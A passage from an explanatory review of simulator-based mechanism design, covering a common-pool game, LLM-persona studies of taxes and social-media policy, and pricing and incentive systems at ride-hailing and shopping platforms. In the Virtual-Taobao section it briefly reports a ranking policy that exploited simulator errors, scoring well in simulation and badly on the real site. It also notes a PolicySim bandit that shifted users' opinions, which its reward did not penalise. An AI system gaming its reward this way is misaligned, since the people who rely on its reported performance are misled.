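Groups earned more under the retrained designer, but their earnings were more equal under the simple rule, roughly as simulations with the virtual players had predicted. The difference in earnings was fairly small. The test statistics imply that a random group under the retrained designer earned more than a random group under the simple rule about 61% of the time, while the group under the simple rule had more equal earnings about 76% of the time. This result is expected, because the designer's only objective was to maximise earnings. When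 Koster and colleagues added a penalty for inequality to the designer's objective in simulation, equality rose and earnings fell.

Players preferred the simple rule. After the game, they rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. If players had voted on the rules, as in Democratic AI, the rule with the higher earnings might well have lost.

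However, the ratings do not isolate the effect of the rule itself. Players under the simple rule had read that it shares with everyone when the pool is large and favours those who return the most when the pool is small. Players under the learned rule had read only that it was meant to make everyone as much money as possible. Each group also rated only the rule it had played under, so nobody compared the two directly. Players may therefore have preferred the simple rule partly because it was properly explained. That is still a practical advantage of a simple rule, since a designer cannot explain a network she does not understand.

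The learned rules may also have seemed unfair in themselves. The preprint shows that they were more likely than the simple rule to exclude players who had just returned a sizeable amount. Those players would have had trouble working out what they had done wrong.

### Repeated games

People who play only once may not have time to find a rule's weaknesses. Experiment 4 therefore had 80 new groups play three games in a row, half under the retrained designer and half under proportional sharing. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. Players earned money for the whole game. The earlier experiments had paid players only up to a randomly chosen round, so coins kept late in the game were less likely to count toward their pay, although the designer's objective weighted every round equally.

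To make the comparison harder, Koster and colleagues told the proportional groups that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer. The retrained designer still did better in all three games, and its lead grew. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen group under the retrained designer earned more than a randomly chosen proportional group about 64% of the time in the first game, 82% in the second and 89% in the third. Earnings rose with experience under the retrained designer and fell under proportional sharing.

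This is reassuring about the retrained designer, but Koster and colleagues did not run the simple rule in repeated games. Under that rule, a player receives 50 coins whenever the pool is full, even if she returned nothing in the previous round, so experienced players could learn to let others refill the pool and then collect. The virtual players might not reliably predict whether this would happen, because their training data came from people who had played only one game.

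### Limits of the study

All the participants came from the UK and the US, and Koster and colleagues collected no data on their age, gender or other characteristics. They do not know whether the rules would work equally well for other groups. They also point out that their game differs from the usual common-pool problem, in which people decide for themselves how much to take. In the game, the designer sets how much each person can take, much as a regulator sets fishing quotas. Players cannot exceed their quota, but in a real fishery a boat with no quota might fish anyway.

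Koster and colleagues say that success in such a stylised game does not guarantee that similar rules would work in more complex settings. For real applications, they suggest looking for cases where data already exist and experiments are safe, such as queues in amusement parks or rewards for contributing to online communities.

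## Policies tested on populations of language-model personas

The virtual players in the common-pool study needed training data from 537 games played by real people, and they could play only that game. A language-model persona needs no such data, and the researcher can state the rule in plain words. The rule can therefore include things that are hard to turn into numbers, such as the wording of a notice or a candidate's promises before a vote.

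Researchers have used personas to search for tax schedules and social-media policies. Neither search ended with a trial on real people, so the evidence on how closely language models match human behavior comes from separate studies that gave both the same task.

### The LLM Economist

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models as both the workers and the planner in the AI Economist's tax problem. In the main experiments, 100 workers and one planner all ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. Each worker had a fixed skill, meaning income per hour of work, drawn from a distribution fitted to US Census Bureau data for 2023. Each also had an age, gender, occupation and short biography. One worker was a 32-year-old who ran a technology start-up, worked more than 60 hours a week and saw higher taxes as a punishment for success.

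Each worker chose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Once per tax year, the planner could move the marginal rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. Workers got the tax revenue back in equal shares. The planner's score was the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's pre-tax income. A gain in utility for someone earning $30,000 therefore counted four times as much as the same gain for someone earning $120,000.

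The models learned through in-context reinforcement learning, which requires no retraining. Each prompt includes a record of earlier choices and their scores, which the model uses to make its next choice. The planner's prompts also included instructions to try varied schedules at first and later settle on the best one. With both instructions, the planner reached 85% of the best achievable welfare. It reached 78% without the instruction to explore and 63% without the instruction to settle.

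The planner also had to give the workers time to adjust, for the same reason that a designer and its participants should not learn at the same speed. It reached 62% of the best welfare with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with tax years of 128 steps. Longer years brought no further gain.

Karten and colleagues gave the workers one of two payoffs. The simpler one has the same general form as the AI Economist's, rising with after-tax income and falling with hours worked. The other also subtracts a fixed penalty, φ, when the worker is unhappy with the tax system. The language model, reasoning in character, decides whether the worker is satisfied. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 kept 68 cents of each extra dollar, more than her target of 65, and paid 22% of her income in tax, less than her limit of 25%. The model judged her satisfied. φ is large enough to halve a worker's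 utility when rates are one bracket out of line with her wishes.

### How the tax schedules compared

With seven brackets and the dissatisfaction penalty, the planner's tax schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US federal rates, while a schedule that Karten and colleagues label "Saez" raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better with three brackets and the simpler payoff. Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez solutions, but it did worse in both of these tests, and they put its shortfall at 10% to 35%.

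The comparison is also less independent of the planner than its label suggests. For the seven-bracket case, Karten and colleagues could not estimate a single elasticity to put into the Saez formula, so they started from the planner's schedule, tried variations on it and kept the best. Such a search should do at least as well as its starting point. Its success shows that the planner missed some nearby improvements, but it does not show how the planner compares with a schedule that economists would have derived independently.

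Much of the 93% gain over the US rates may come from the penalty. Dissatisfaction halves a worker's utility, so a schedule that satisfied every dissatisfied worker could double their utility without changing anyone's income or hours. For one worker whom Karten and colleagues followed, the penalty initially lowered utility by about 30,000 units, and the final schedule removed almost all of that loss. Census data don't show how large the penalty should be, or whether an entrepreneur becomes dissatisfied when she keeps 64 cents of a dollar instead of 65.

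The census data make the starting distribution of incomes realistic, but a tax designer also needs to know how incomes change when tax rates do. In the simulation, the share of workers in each pre-tax bracket stayed stable while the planner redistributed income. Redistribution costs little if people barely respond to taxes, so a simulation that understates their response would make generous schedules look better than they are. The workers' prompts also steered them towards the assumed payoff. In one example, the worker reads that working less lowered its utility and that it therefore needs to work more hours. A language model that follows such advice behaves much like a reward-maximising agent, even though it has been given a persona.

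Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. At the end of each tax year, candidates published a platform and a tax schedule, and the workers voted. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility than the other two. In a society of 100, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose sharply under good schedules and drifted under poor ones. Koster and colleagues acknowledged the same risk to minorities in Democratic AI, where real people voted. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, language models played both the workers and the planner, so no real person faced any of the schedules.

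### PolicySim

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied personas to social media, where the mechanism is the rule that determines who sees which posts. Platforms usually compare such rules in A/B tests, which test different versions on different groups of real users and so can do harm before anyone notices.

These personas drew on much more behavioural data than those in the LLM Economist. Huang and colleagues used Twitter records from 2020 covering 229,000 users and 33.5 million tweets. From each user's posts and account details, they extracted a likely identity, interests, writing style and habits of interaction. They then tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, in two stages. First, they trained it to reproduce what a user actually did and wrote, given descriptions of the user and an event. Then they trained it to prefer the user's real response to alternatives generated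 by the untuned model.

A contextual bandit chose the interventions. This algorithm repeatedly picks an option, observes the reward and uses it to improve later picks. To change recommendations, it chose which post to show to which user. To control exposure, it chose how likely each user's posts were to reach others. One neural network predicted each option's reward, and a second predicted the first one's error. The bandit ranked options by the sum of the two predictions, so it also tried options that it might have undervalued. Its description of each user included information about neighbouring accounts, because neighbours influence one another.

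One goal was to get people with opposing views to interact without hostility. The reward for showing a post was

*r* = ½|*s*₁ − *s*₂| × *h* × max(0, 1 − 4τ)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the stances of the writer and the reader, from −1 to 1. The weight *h* depends on the type of reaction, and τ is the toxicity of the response, from 0 to 1. If the two hold opposite views and the reader replies with a toxicity of 0.05, the reward is 0.8*h*. At 0.25 or above it is zero. For a separate goal, limiting misinformation, the bandit controlled exposure after 20% of the users had posted a false claim.

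The table compares the result with no adaptive policy and with two standard bandit methods.

| Policy | Interactions across views | Toxicity | Average stance | Misinformation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive policy | 4% | 0.056 | 0.01 | 40% |
| ε-greedy | 14% | 0.043 | 0.18 | 26% |
| UCB | 50% | 0.063 | 0.03 | 30% |
| PolicySim | 56% | 0.039 | 0.38 | 24% |

PolicySim did best on both goals, but it also moved the average user from neutral to clearly in favour of anti-abortion legislation, the topic used in the test. The reward had no term for average opinion, so the bandit was not penalised for this shift. A platform that used the policy to encourage dialogue could be accused of campaigning.

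Huang and colleagues checked realism in several ways. Tuning raised the model's accuracy at predicting what type of action a user would take from 60.6% to 65.6%, and made its posts more similar to real ones. But when another language model rated how convincingly the agents behaved, the tuned model scored 59 out of 100, while an untuned Llama model scored 72. To check how opinion changed over time, they fed the simulation news about the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the US. Average support for anti-abortion legislation fell quickly and then rose slowly. They say this mirrors the "expected" path of public opinion, but they did not compare it with polls.

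None of these checks measures how users respond when the platform changes what they see. A model can imitate a user's posts well and still be wrong about whether that user would answer an opponent politely. Huang and colleagues tested the policies only on simulated users, so nobody knows whether the gains would appear on a real platform.

### The case from predicting experiments

The strongest evidence for personas comes from survey experiments, in which people read different texts and then answer questions. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 such experiments with nationally representative US samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would, then compared its answers across conditions.

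The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The model was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that had not appeared by the model's training cutoff, so memorization cannot easily explain it.

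The same approach's predictions correlated less strongly with the results of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once, but the correlations were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. This result is more relevant to a designer, because designers usually have to choose among many ways of achieving one goal.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, the fine-tuned model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's.

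Personas can also predict some effects on groups. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments in which people decided as a group of equals or advised a leader. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because random guesses would match at least five of the six 11% of the time.

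These studies mostly changed what people read, whereas an incentive designer changes what they earn and cares more about the size of an effect. In the 70 survey experiments, the model systematically overestimated effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) also reports that several models predicted the direction of the main effects correctly but differed widely on their size. A designer can still use such forecasts to rank messages that cost the same, but not to set the size of a bonus.

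### Right for the group, wrong for the individual

A simulation can also match a group's overall behaviour while getting individual members' behaviour wrong. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. In each round, every player in a network chose whether to cooperate with all of her neighbours or defect against all of them. Two cooperating neighbours earned 7 units each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperating neighbour, who earned nothing, and two defectors also earned nothing.

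Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine open models, which cooperated at very different rates, and continued with the Llama 4 model that came closest to the human average. Its agents reproduced the general course of the experiment, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Part of this match comes from having picked the model closest to the human average out of nine.

The agents differed from one another much less than people did. The table shows the share of rounds in which an average player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets. Each player had four neighbours in the grid and between 2 and 16 in the uneven network.

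| Network | People | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, neighbours reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, neighbours reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The spread matters because it can determine whether a policy works. Suppose 100 people cooperate 40% of the time on average, and a designer can exclude the 20 who cooperate least. If 40 people always cooperate and 60 never do, excluding 20 of the 60 raises the average to 50%. If instead everyone cooperates at random with a probability of 40%, the bottom 20 cooperated least only by chance, and excluding them doesn't change the expected cooperation rate. A simulation that gave everyone this same probability would match the first group's average but wrongly predict that exclusion has no effect.

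The agents also followed different rules from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how each player's chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours had cooperated in the previous round. In the fixed grid, the agents' chance of cooperating again after cooperating differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points. After a player defected, having more neighbours who cooperated had opposite effects on agents and people.

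An error of this kind could make an intervention fail. The trained planner that McKee and colleagues tested on networks of real people moved defectors into neighbourhoods full of cooperators. The success of that strategy depends on how defectors respond to cooperative neighbours. A planner trained on the Llama agents would have learned from the wrong response, even though total cooperation in its simulator looked about right.

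Adding variety only partly solves the problem. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the agents with players who chose at random, the 39-point error fell to 25 points, but the rules still differed from people's. Giving the agents different personas made no consistent difference. *CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) adds variety more systematically. It starts from a shared language-model answer and uses a separate generative model to add a personal bias for each simulated participant. This brought the spread of answers closer to that of real crowds in tasks such as voting and product ratings, but these tasks did not test whether each simulated person would react correctly to a new incentive.

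### Predicting behaviour under new payoffs

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, tested fidelity under new rules directly in three kinds of game, all with real money at stake:

- In public-goods games, players decided how much to contribute to a shared account. The simulator learned from 366 games, each with its own design, and predicted 250 games under 40 new designs. The designs varied in features such as group size, the return on contributions and whether players could punish each other.
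- In bargaining games, three players traded chips whose values were private. The simulator learned from games with two or three types of chip and predicted games with four.
- In money-request games, each of two players asked for an amount within a range, originally 11 to 20. Each received what she asked for, plus a bonus if her request stood in a certain relation to the other player's, such as being exactly one lower. The simulator learned from 596 payoff designs and predicted 884 new ones.

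Na and colleagues had a language model read the records of the earlier players and score each one from 0 to 10 on traits taken from the research literature. In public-goods games, one trait was how sharply a player cut her contributions after others behaved badly. A player who gave 20, 20 and 18 coins, then 4 after two others gave nothing, might score 8. A second language model then played the new games using these profiles. Na and colleagues used the earlier games to find which traits improved the predictions, and fixed the choice before the final test.

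In the table, 0 means the simulation did no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 means it was as close to the human results as another human sample would typically be.

| Game | No profile | Best general persona | One selected trait | All traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Money request | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

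A single well-chosen trait did better than a rich biography. In the public-goods games, backstories built from demographic survey data scored −8.7, no better than giving the model no description. This is a reason to doubt simulations like the LLM Economist, whose personas come from demographic data and invented biographies. The right trait also depends on the game. A trait selected for the money-request game lowered the public-goods score to −68.

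These scores are the most encouraging evidence so far that personas can predict behaviour under new rules, but they only partly show whether personas can predict how behaviour differs between designs, which is what a designer most needs to know. In the money-request games, Na and colleagues pooled all the designs that shared a bonus rule before comparing people with the simulation. Suppose people ask for 20 under one payoff and 11 under another, while the simulation predicts 11 and 20. The pooled requests match perfectly, but both predictions are wrong, and a designer who relied on them would choose the wrong payoff.

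When Na and colleagues scored each payoff design separately, the advantage of using the selected trait disappeared. The average error was 0.32 of the permitted range with the trait and 0.27 with no profile. They conclude that the pooled improvement does not show that the trait helps predict how people respond to a particular change in payoffs.

This separate test has its own weakness, because it compared a single simulated request per design with an average of fewer than three human ones. Such a test favours safe guesses over realistic variety. If people ask for 17, 18 and 19 equally often, a simulator that always answers 18 is off by 0.67 on average, while a perfect simulator, which draws at random from the same three numbers, is off by 0.89. The profiles may therefore be better than the test suggests, but finding out would require many simulated requests per design.

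The public-goods result is more useful to a designer because Na and colleagues scored each of the 40 new designs separately. The typical gap between the simulated and human results was 0.15 on a scale from 0 (nobody contributes) to 1 (everyone contributes everything). The gap was 0.26 without a profile, and it would be about 0.09 between two human samples. A simulator with an error of 0.15 could help rule out designs that fail badly, but it could easily rank two good ones in the wrong order. The new designs were also only partly new, since for each game Na and colleagues took profiles only from earlier games with the same options to communicate, reward and punish.

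*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about using personas to study bonuses for effort. In its experiment, 23 language models did eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer, some told the model to behave like a human participant, and some did both. None of these prompts detectably changed performance. The models solved every addition problem under the neutral prompt, so money could not have improved that score, but a model convincingly imitating a human would have made some mistakes.

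The finding rules out simulating a bonus scheme by having personas do the work and counting what they produce. A language model does not get tired or bored, and a promised payment changes nothing for it. A researcher could still ask the model to predict how many tables a tired student would finish at 10 cents each, but Belotti and colleagues did not test such forecasts about people.

### Screening with personas and correcting with people

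*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes AgentA/B, an experiment in which 1,000 language-model agents used two versions of Amazon's website. The agents behaved measurably differently on the two versions. But this kind of comparison estimates an effect on agents, and adding more agents makes the estimate more precise but no closer to the effect on people.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish two defensible uses of personas. In exploratory use, personas help researchers decide what to test on people. In calibrated use, researchers combine simulated answers with human ones and correct for the difference. Hullman and colleagues reject replacing people with personas on one task because the personas matched people on a related task. The personas may have matched because their training data included the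 original study. Predictions that are accurate on average can also still give the wrong effect. If drivers work 10 extra hours at a low bonus and 12 at a high one, and personas predict 8 and 14, the average error is zero but the predicted effect of the higher bonus is three times the real one.

Exploratory use is safe in the sense that promising ideas are still tested on people, but it saves money only if personas can separate good ideas from bad ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. At these rates, a designer who screens 100 ideas, of which 10 work, would keep 8 good ones and 75 bad ones. She would discard only 17 ideas, and one chosen from the rest would be no more likely to work than one chosen from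 the original 100. Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect real effects, which would make the models look worse than they are. Still, ranking ideas by the size of the predicted effect is likely to work better than keeping every idea with a significant one.

Calibrated use starts with a human trial. The simplest version estimates an average as

estimate = *H* − λ(*P*₁ − *P*₂)

where *H* is the average among the people in the trial, *P*₁ is what personas predicted for those same people, and *P*₂ is what they predicted for a much larger group from the same population. Suppose that the ride-hailing platform pays 50 drivers a $5 bonus, and they work an average of 12 extra hours. Personas had predicted 18 hours for these drivers and 20 for the whole workforce. With λ = 1, the estimate is 12 − (18 − 20) = 14 hours. The personas were 6 hours too high for the drivers in the trial,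 but this error largely cancels out because it affects both predictions. What remains is the hint that the 50 drivers were less keen than average. If the personas predict individual drivers poorly, the method chooses a λ close to 0 and relies on the human result.

The gains so far are small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps researchers choose among such methods and divide a budget between human participants and model predictions. Better models should make the predictions worth more. When Na and colleagues switched the simulator from GPT-5-mini to the stronger GPT-5.1, the bargaining score without any profile rose from about 40 to 92, but the public-goods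 score did not improve.

Calibration also cannot replace a live trial, because it needs people who have already faced the rule. It may, however, allow the platform to run a slightly smaller trial.

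## Prices, discounts and bonuses on commercial platforms

A company that runs a shopping site or a ride-hailing app has less need of personas. It records millions of its customers' decisions and can try a new price on some customers the same day, so it can fit a simulator to real behaviour and test the resulting rule on them. These live tests are the most direct evidence on transfer. But the logs have a weakness that data from a well-run experiment don't have, because someone chose the past prices and bonuses for a reason, often with particular people in mind.

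### Fitting a simulator to the logs

*Data-Driven Simulation of Ride-Hailing Services using Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Jayasinghe, Jayatilaka and colleagues, 2021) models the drivers of a ride-hailing company in Sri Lanka. The company's logs for February 2020 covered nearly 6.7 million trip requests to 28,982 drivers around Colombo. A neural network learned to imitate the drivers' decisions to accept or reject a trip, based on factors such as the trip's length, the distance to the passenger and the time of day. Its acceptance rates had a correlation of 0.875 with the real ones.

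Imitation alone cannot show what drivers would do at a fare nobody has paid, so Jayasinghe and colleagues trained the network further by reinforcement learning under each new fare. The network's payoff was the fare plus any weekly reward, minus driving costs and the value of the driver's time. When fares rose by 30%, the simulated drivers accepted more trips of every length. When peak fares rose from two to three times the off-peak rate, they accepted more trips at peak hours and slightly fewer at other times.

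These responses are plausible, but the correlation of 0.875 supports only the imitation step. The response to new fares depends on a payoff that the researchers assumed, and they did not check it on real drivers.

### Incentives aimed at selected people

A simulator can also learn the wrong response from the logs themselves. Suppose a platform has 100 commuters and 100 occasional riders. A discount raises a commuter's rides from 8 to 10 a month, while an occasional rider takes 2 with or without one. The marketing team expects this and sends most of the discounts to commuters.

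| | Got the discount | Average rides | Got no discount | Average rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 90 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Occasional riders | 10 | 2 | 90 | 2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 9.2 | 100 | 2.6 |

A simulator trained only on data about discounts and rides estimates the discount's effect as the whole difference of 6.6 rides, but sending the discount to everyone would add an average of only one ride per person. This error is called confounding, and it occurs because being a commuter affected both a person's chance of a discount and the number of rides she took.

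If the logs record who commutes, the platform can correct the error by giving more weight to rare combinations. Each of the 10 commuters without a discount counts ten times, as does each of the 10 occasional riders with one, while everyone else counts slightly more than once. The averages become 6 rides with the discount and 5 without, which gives the correct effect of one extra ride. The correction fails if the logs don't record who commutes, or if every commuter got the discount, because then there are no commuters without it to compare them with.

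Confounding can even reverse the sign of an effect. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studied a large food-delivery platform that paid couriers allowances at certain times of day. Because staff tended to raise the allowance when couriers were scarce, a standard model that fitted the logs well wrongly predicted that larger allowances would reduce the supply of couriers, and a designer who trusted it would have cancelled the allowances.

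In artificial tests, Chen and colleagues found that reweighting also failed when past decisions involved very little randomness. Their own method, GALILEO, is designed to make the model accurate under many possible rules, including those where its predictions would be worst. Behaviour under those rules can't be observed, so GALILEO approximates them by giving more weight to logged records that the model reproduces badly.

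The corrected model predicted that larger allowances would attract more couriers. Chen and colleagues then collected data from randomised trials and found that the corrected model's predictions ranked the effects of allowances sensibly, while the standard model's did not. In live tests in six cities, a rule planned with the corrected model raised supply by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points. The randomised data were valuable because they tested the simulator separately from the rule.

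### Ride discounts and a fitted demand model

Wu, Li and Qin (2022), in *Spatio-temporal Incentives Optimization for Ride-hailing Services with Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed discounts for passengers who had looked up a price but not yet requested a ride. They used data on more than three million trips from two weeks in April 2020, one week for training and one for testing. A demand model estimated how much each discount, from 0% to 25%, would raise the chance of a request.

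A second model estimated the value of having a driver in each part of the city at each time of day, since a trip also moves the driver. Suppose a discount raises the chance of a $20 ride by 10 percentage points, and a driver completes 90% of requested rides. If the destination is worth $4 more to the driver than the starting point, and the designer gives fare and location a weight of one half each, the discount scores 0.1 × 0.9 × (10 + 2) = 1.08. If the destination is worth $4 less, the score is 0.72. An optimiser then chose the set of discounts with the highest total score within the budget.

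Forecast fare revenue for the test week was 3.7% higher on weekdays and 3.18% higher at weekends than under the platform's old discounts, for the same budget. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods did slightly worse than the old discounts, though they also spent less. When Wu and colleagues added their budget optimiser to one of these methods, the gains were 3.7% and 3.17%. Most of the forecast gain therefore seems to come from dividing the budget well rather than from the learning method.

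Wu and colleagues published no live test. They checked that simulated revenue followed real revenue through the day, but only under the old discounts. They used the same demand model to help choose the new discounts and to evaluate them, so any discount whose effect the model overestimated would have looked like a success.

A demand model can also go out of date when a rival changes its prices. Shi, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Order Acquisition Under Competitive Pressure*, studied apps that list several ride-hailing companies and preselect the cheapest for the passenger. They split a company's chance of completing a ride into

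*z* = *w* × *f*ᵢₙ + (1 − *w*) × *f*ₒᵤₜ

where *w* is the chance of being preselected with a given coupon, and *f*ᵢₙ and *f*ₒᵤₜ are the chances of completing the ride with and without preselection. If these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, *z* is 0.2. If a rival's price cut lowers *w* to 0.2, *z* falls to 0.1, although passengers' habits have not changed. The company can therefore keep updating *w* from recent results without refitting the whole model. The researchers trained and evaluated their coupon rule in a simulator called RideGym, so its gains are simulated too.

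### Reserve prices at Baidu

In *Reinforcement Mechanism Design, with Applications to Dynamic Pricing in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2017), the designer sets reserve prices (minimum bids) for advertising slots on the Chinese search engine Baidu. The data cover eight months of bids on 400 keywords. For each keyword, at most three advertisers supply at least 80% of the revenue. A recurrent neural network predicts each major advertiser's bids for the next day from recent bids and results such as clicks and payments. A search algorithm looks several steps ahead and can raise or lower each reserve price by 5% at a time.

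A seller who doesn't model how bidders respond would choose the reserve price that earns the most from today's bids. In simulation, that reserve raised revenue sharply on the first day, but revenue then fell steeply as advertisers adapted. Over 120 simulated days, the gradual policy earned more than that reserve, Baidu's existing reserves or a flat reserve of 50 cents.

Shen and colleagues plotted the gain without stating its size and published no live test. They also note that Baidu's past reserves had been mild, so the data contained little evidence about how advertisers respond to aggressive ones. They cite a live experiment at Yahoo in which reserves based on auction theory increased revenue, but that experiment did not use a learned model of bidders.

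### Virtual-Taobao

In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) avoided confounding by first running a random policy for ranking search results on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and recording about 400 million interactions. The system ranks products and does not set prices, but the study is one of the clearest early tests of a simulator on real customers.

One neural network generated shoppers and their searches, and a second determined whether each shopper would buy something, turn the page or leave. A third learned to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones, while the second learned to make them harder to tell apart. A model imitating the search engine was trained at the same time, so the second network learned from changing search results.

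The ranking policy learned to exploit the simulator's errors, doing well in simulation and badly on the real site. Shi and colleagues reduced this problem by penalising ranking settings that were larger than most of those in the logs. If *a* is the list of settings and *r* the original reward, the new reward was

*r*′ = *r* / (1 + max(‖*a*‖ − 0.01, 0))

where ‖*a*‖ is the overall size of the settings. A policy with settings of size 0.51 therefore kept only two-thirds of its reward. On the real site, policies trained with this penalty sold more than policies trained without it.

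In live tests, the learned policy earned over 2% more revenue than two simpler policies trained on the same data. Shoppers bought something on 10.1% of the pages it produced, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the other two. These comparisons do not show that it beat Taobao's usual ranking system. The simulator did not predict prices or the number of customers, so there is no simulated revenue gain to compare with the live one.

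Shi and colleagues also tested how quickly a policy goes out of date, using simulators built from later data. A policy trained on simulated shoppers that only imitated the logs performed worse than random ranking after a month. The policy trained in Virtual-Taobao lost its advantage more slowly.

### DiDi's drivers and hidden confounders

The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi recommends programmes to its drivers to help them complete more orders. Drivers also respond to things missing from the logs, such as special events. In *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation*, Shang, Qin and colleagues (2019) tried to account for these influences by adding a "hidden policy" to the simulator. The hidden policy produces an extra signal that, together with the recommended programme, affects the simulated driver's response.

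They compared this simulator, DEMER, with three others on later data. In the table, a higher likelihood means better predictions of individual steps. The other columns show the correlation between simulated and real trends in orders and driver income, where 1 is perfect.

| Simulator | Log-likelihood | Orders | Driver income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 18.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial imitation of drivers | 17.85 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
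| Adversarial imitation of drivers and platform | 14.52 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DEMER | 21.21 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Direct imitation predicted individual steps fairly well but did not predict the trends at all, so a designer needs to test whole simulated histories as well as single decisions.

DEMER did best overall, but the name of its extra component overstates what the component does. This hidden policy calculates its signal from the driver's record and the recommended programme, both of which are in the logs, so it cannot account for something the logs leave out, such as a concert that evening. It may still make the driver model more flexible in a useful way.

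Shang and colleagues then trained a recommendation policy in DEMER and tested it in three cities, randomly assigning half the drivers to the new policy and half to the existing one. Drivers under the new policy completed 11.74% more orders and earned 8.71% more. The simulated gain appears only in a chart.

The live result is impressive, but the two groups of drivers served the same cities, so one group could have gained orders at the other's expense. For example, if drivers under the new policy completed 528 of 1,000 orders and the others completed 472, the first group would have completed about 12% more even if the total had not changed. The test also did not include a policy trained in any of the other simulators, so it does not show how much the hidden policy contributed.

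### Bonuses for watching advertisements

A more recent test from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gives better evidence about what a simulator adds. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that offers users a small bonus for watching an advertisement. The platform makes the offer before it knows what the advertiser will pay. Users can receive several offers within about an hour, and one bonus can affect their interest in the next.

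The simulator predicts whether a user will accept an offer, whether she will finish watching, how much the advertiser will pay, and how the user's recent behaviour will change. Suppose half of users accept an offer with a 5-cent bonus, 80% of those finish watching and earn the bonus, and each accepted offer brings in 12 cents. The expected profit per offer is 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 4 cents. If a 10-cent bonus raises acceptance to 60% and completion to 90%, the expected profit falls to 1.8 cents.

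Zhao and colleagues trained the policy on a mixture of logged and simulated offers. They also lowered its estimates for bonuses that performed well in the simulator but had little data in the logs to support them. They used a separate model, fitted to the logs, to screen each new policy before a live test.

The resulting policy increased net profit per user by 7.96% over an earlier reinforcement-learning policy. When ByteDance went back to a version of the same learning method without the simulator, profit fell by 6.56%. This second comparison comes close to isolating the simulator's effect, unlike most live tests, which compare a whole new system with an old one. But the version without the simulator also lacked the extra caution about poorly supported bonuses, which may explain part of the drop. The method also models only short sessions, so users could still come to expect larger bonuses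 over several months.

### Simulated gains beside live ones

The four earlier systems that trained discounts, reserves, rankings or driver programmes offer few direct comparisons:

| Source | Simulated gain | Live gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Fare revenue +3.7% on weekdays, +3.18% at weekends | No live test published |
| Shen and colleagues | Higher revenue, shown in a chart | No live test published |
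| Shi and colleagues (Taobao) | No revenue forecast | Revenue up more than 2% |
| Shang and colleagues | More orders, shown in a chart | Orders +11.74%, driver income +8.71% |

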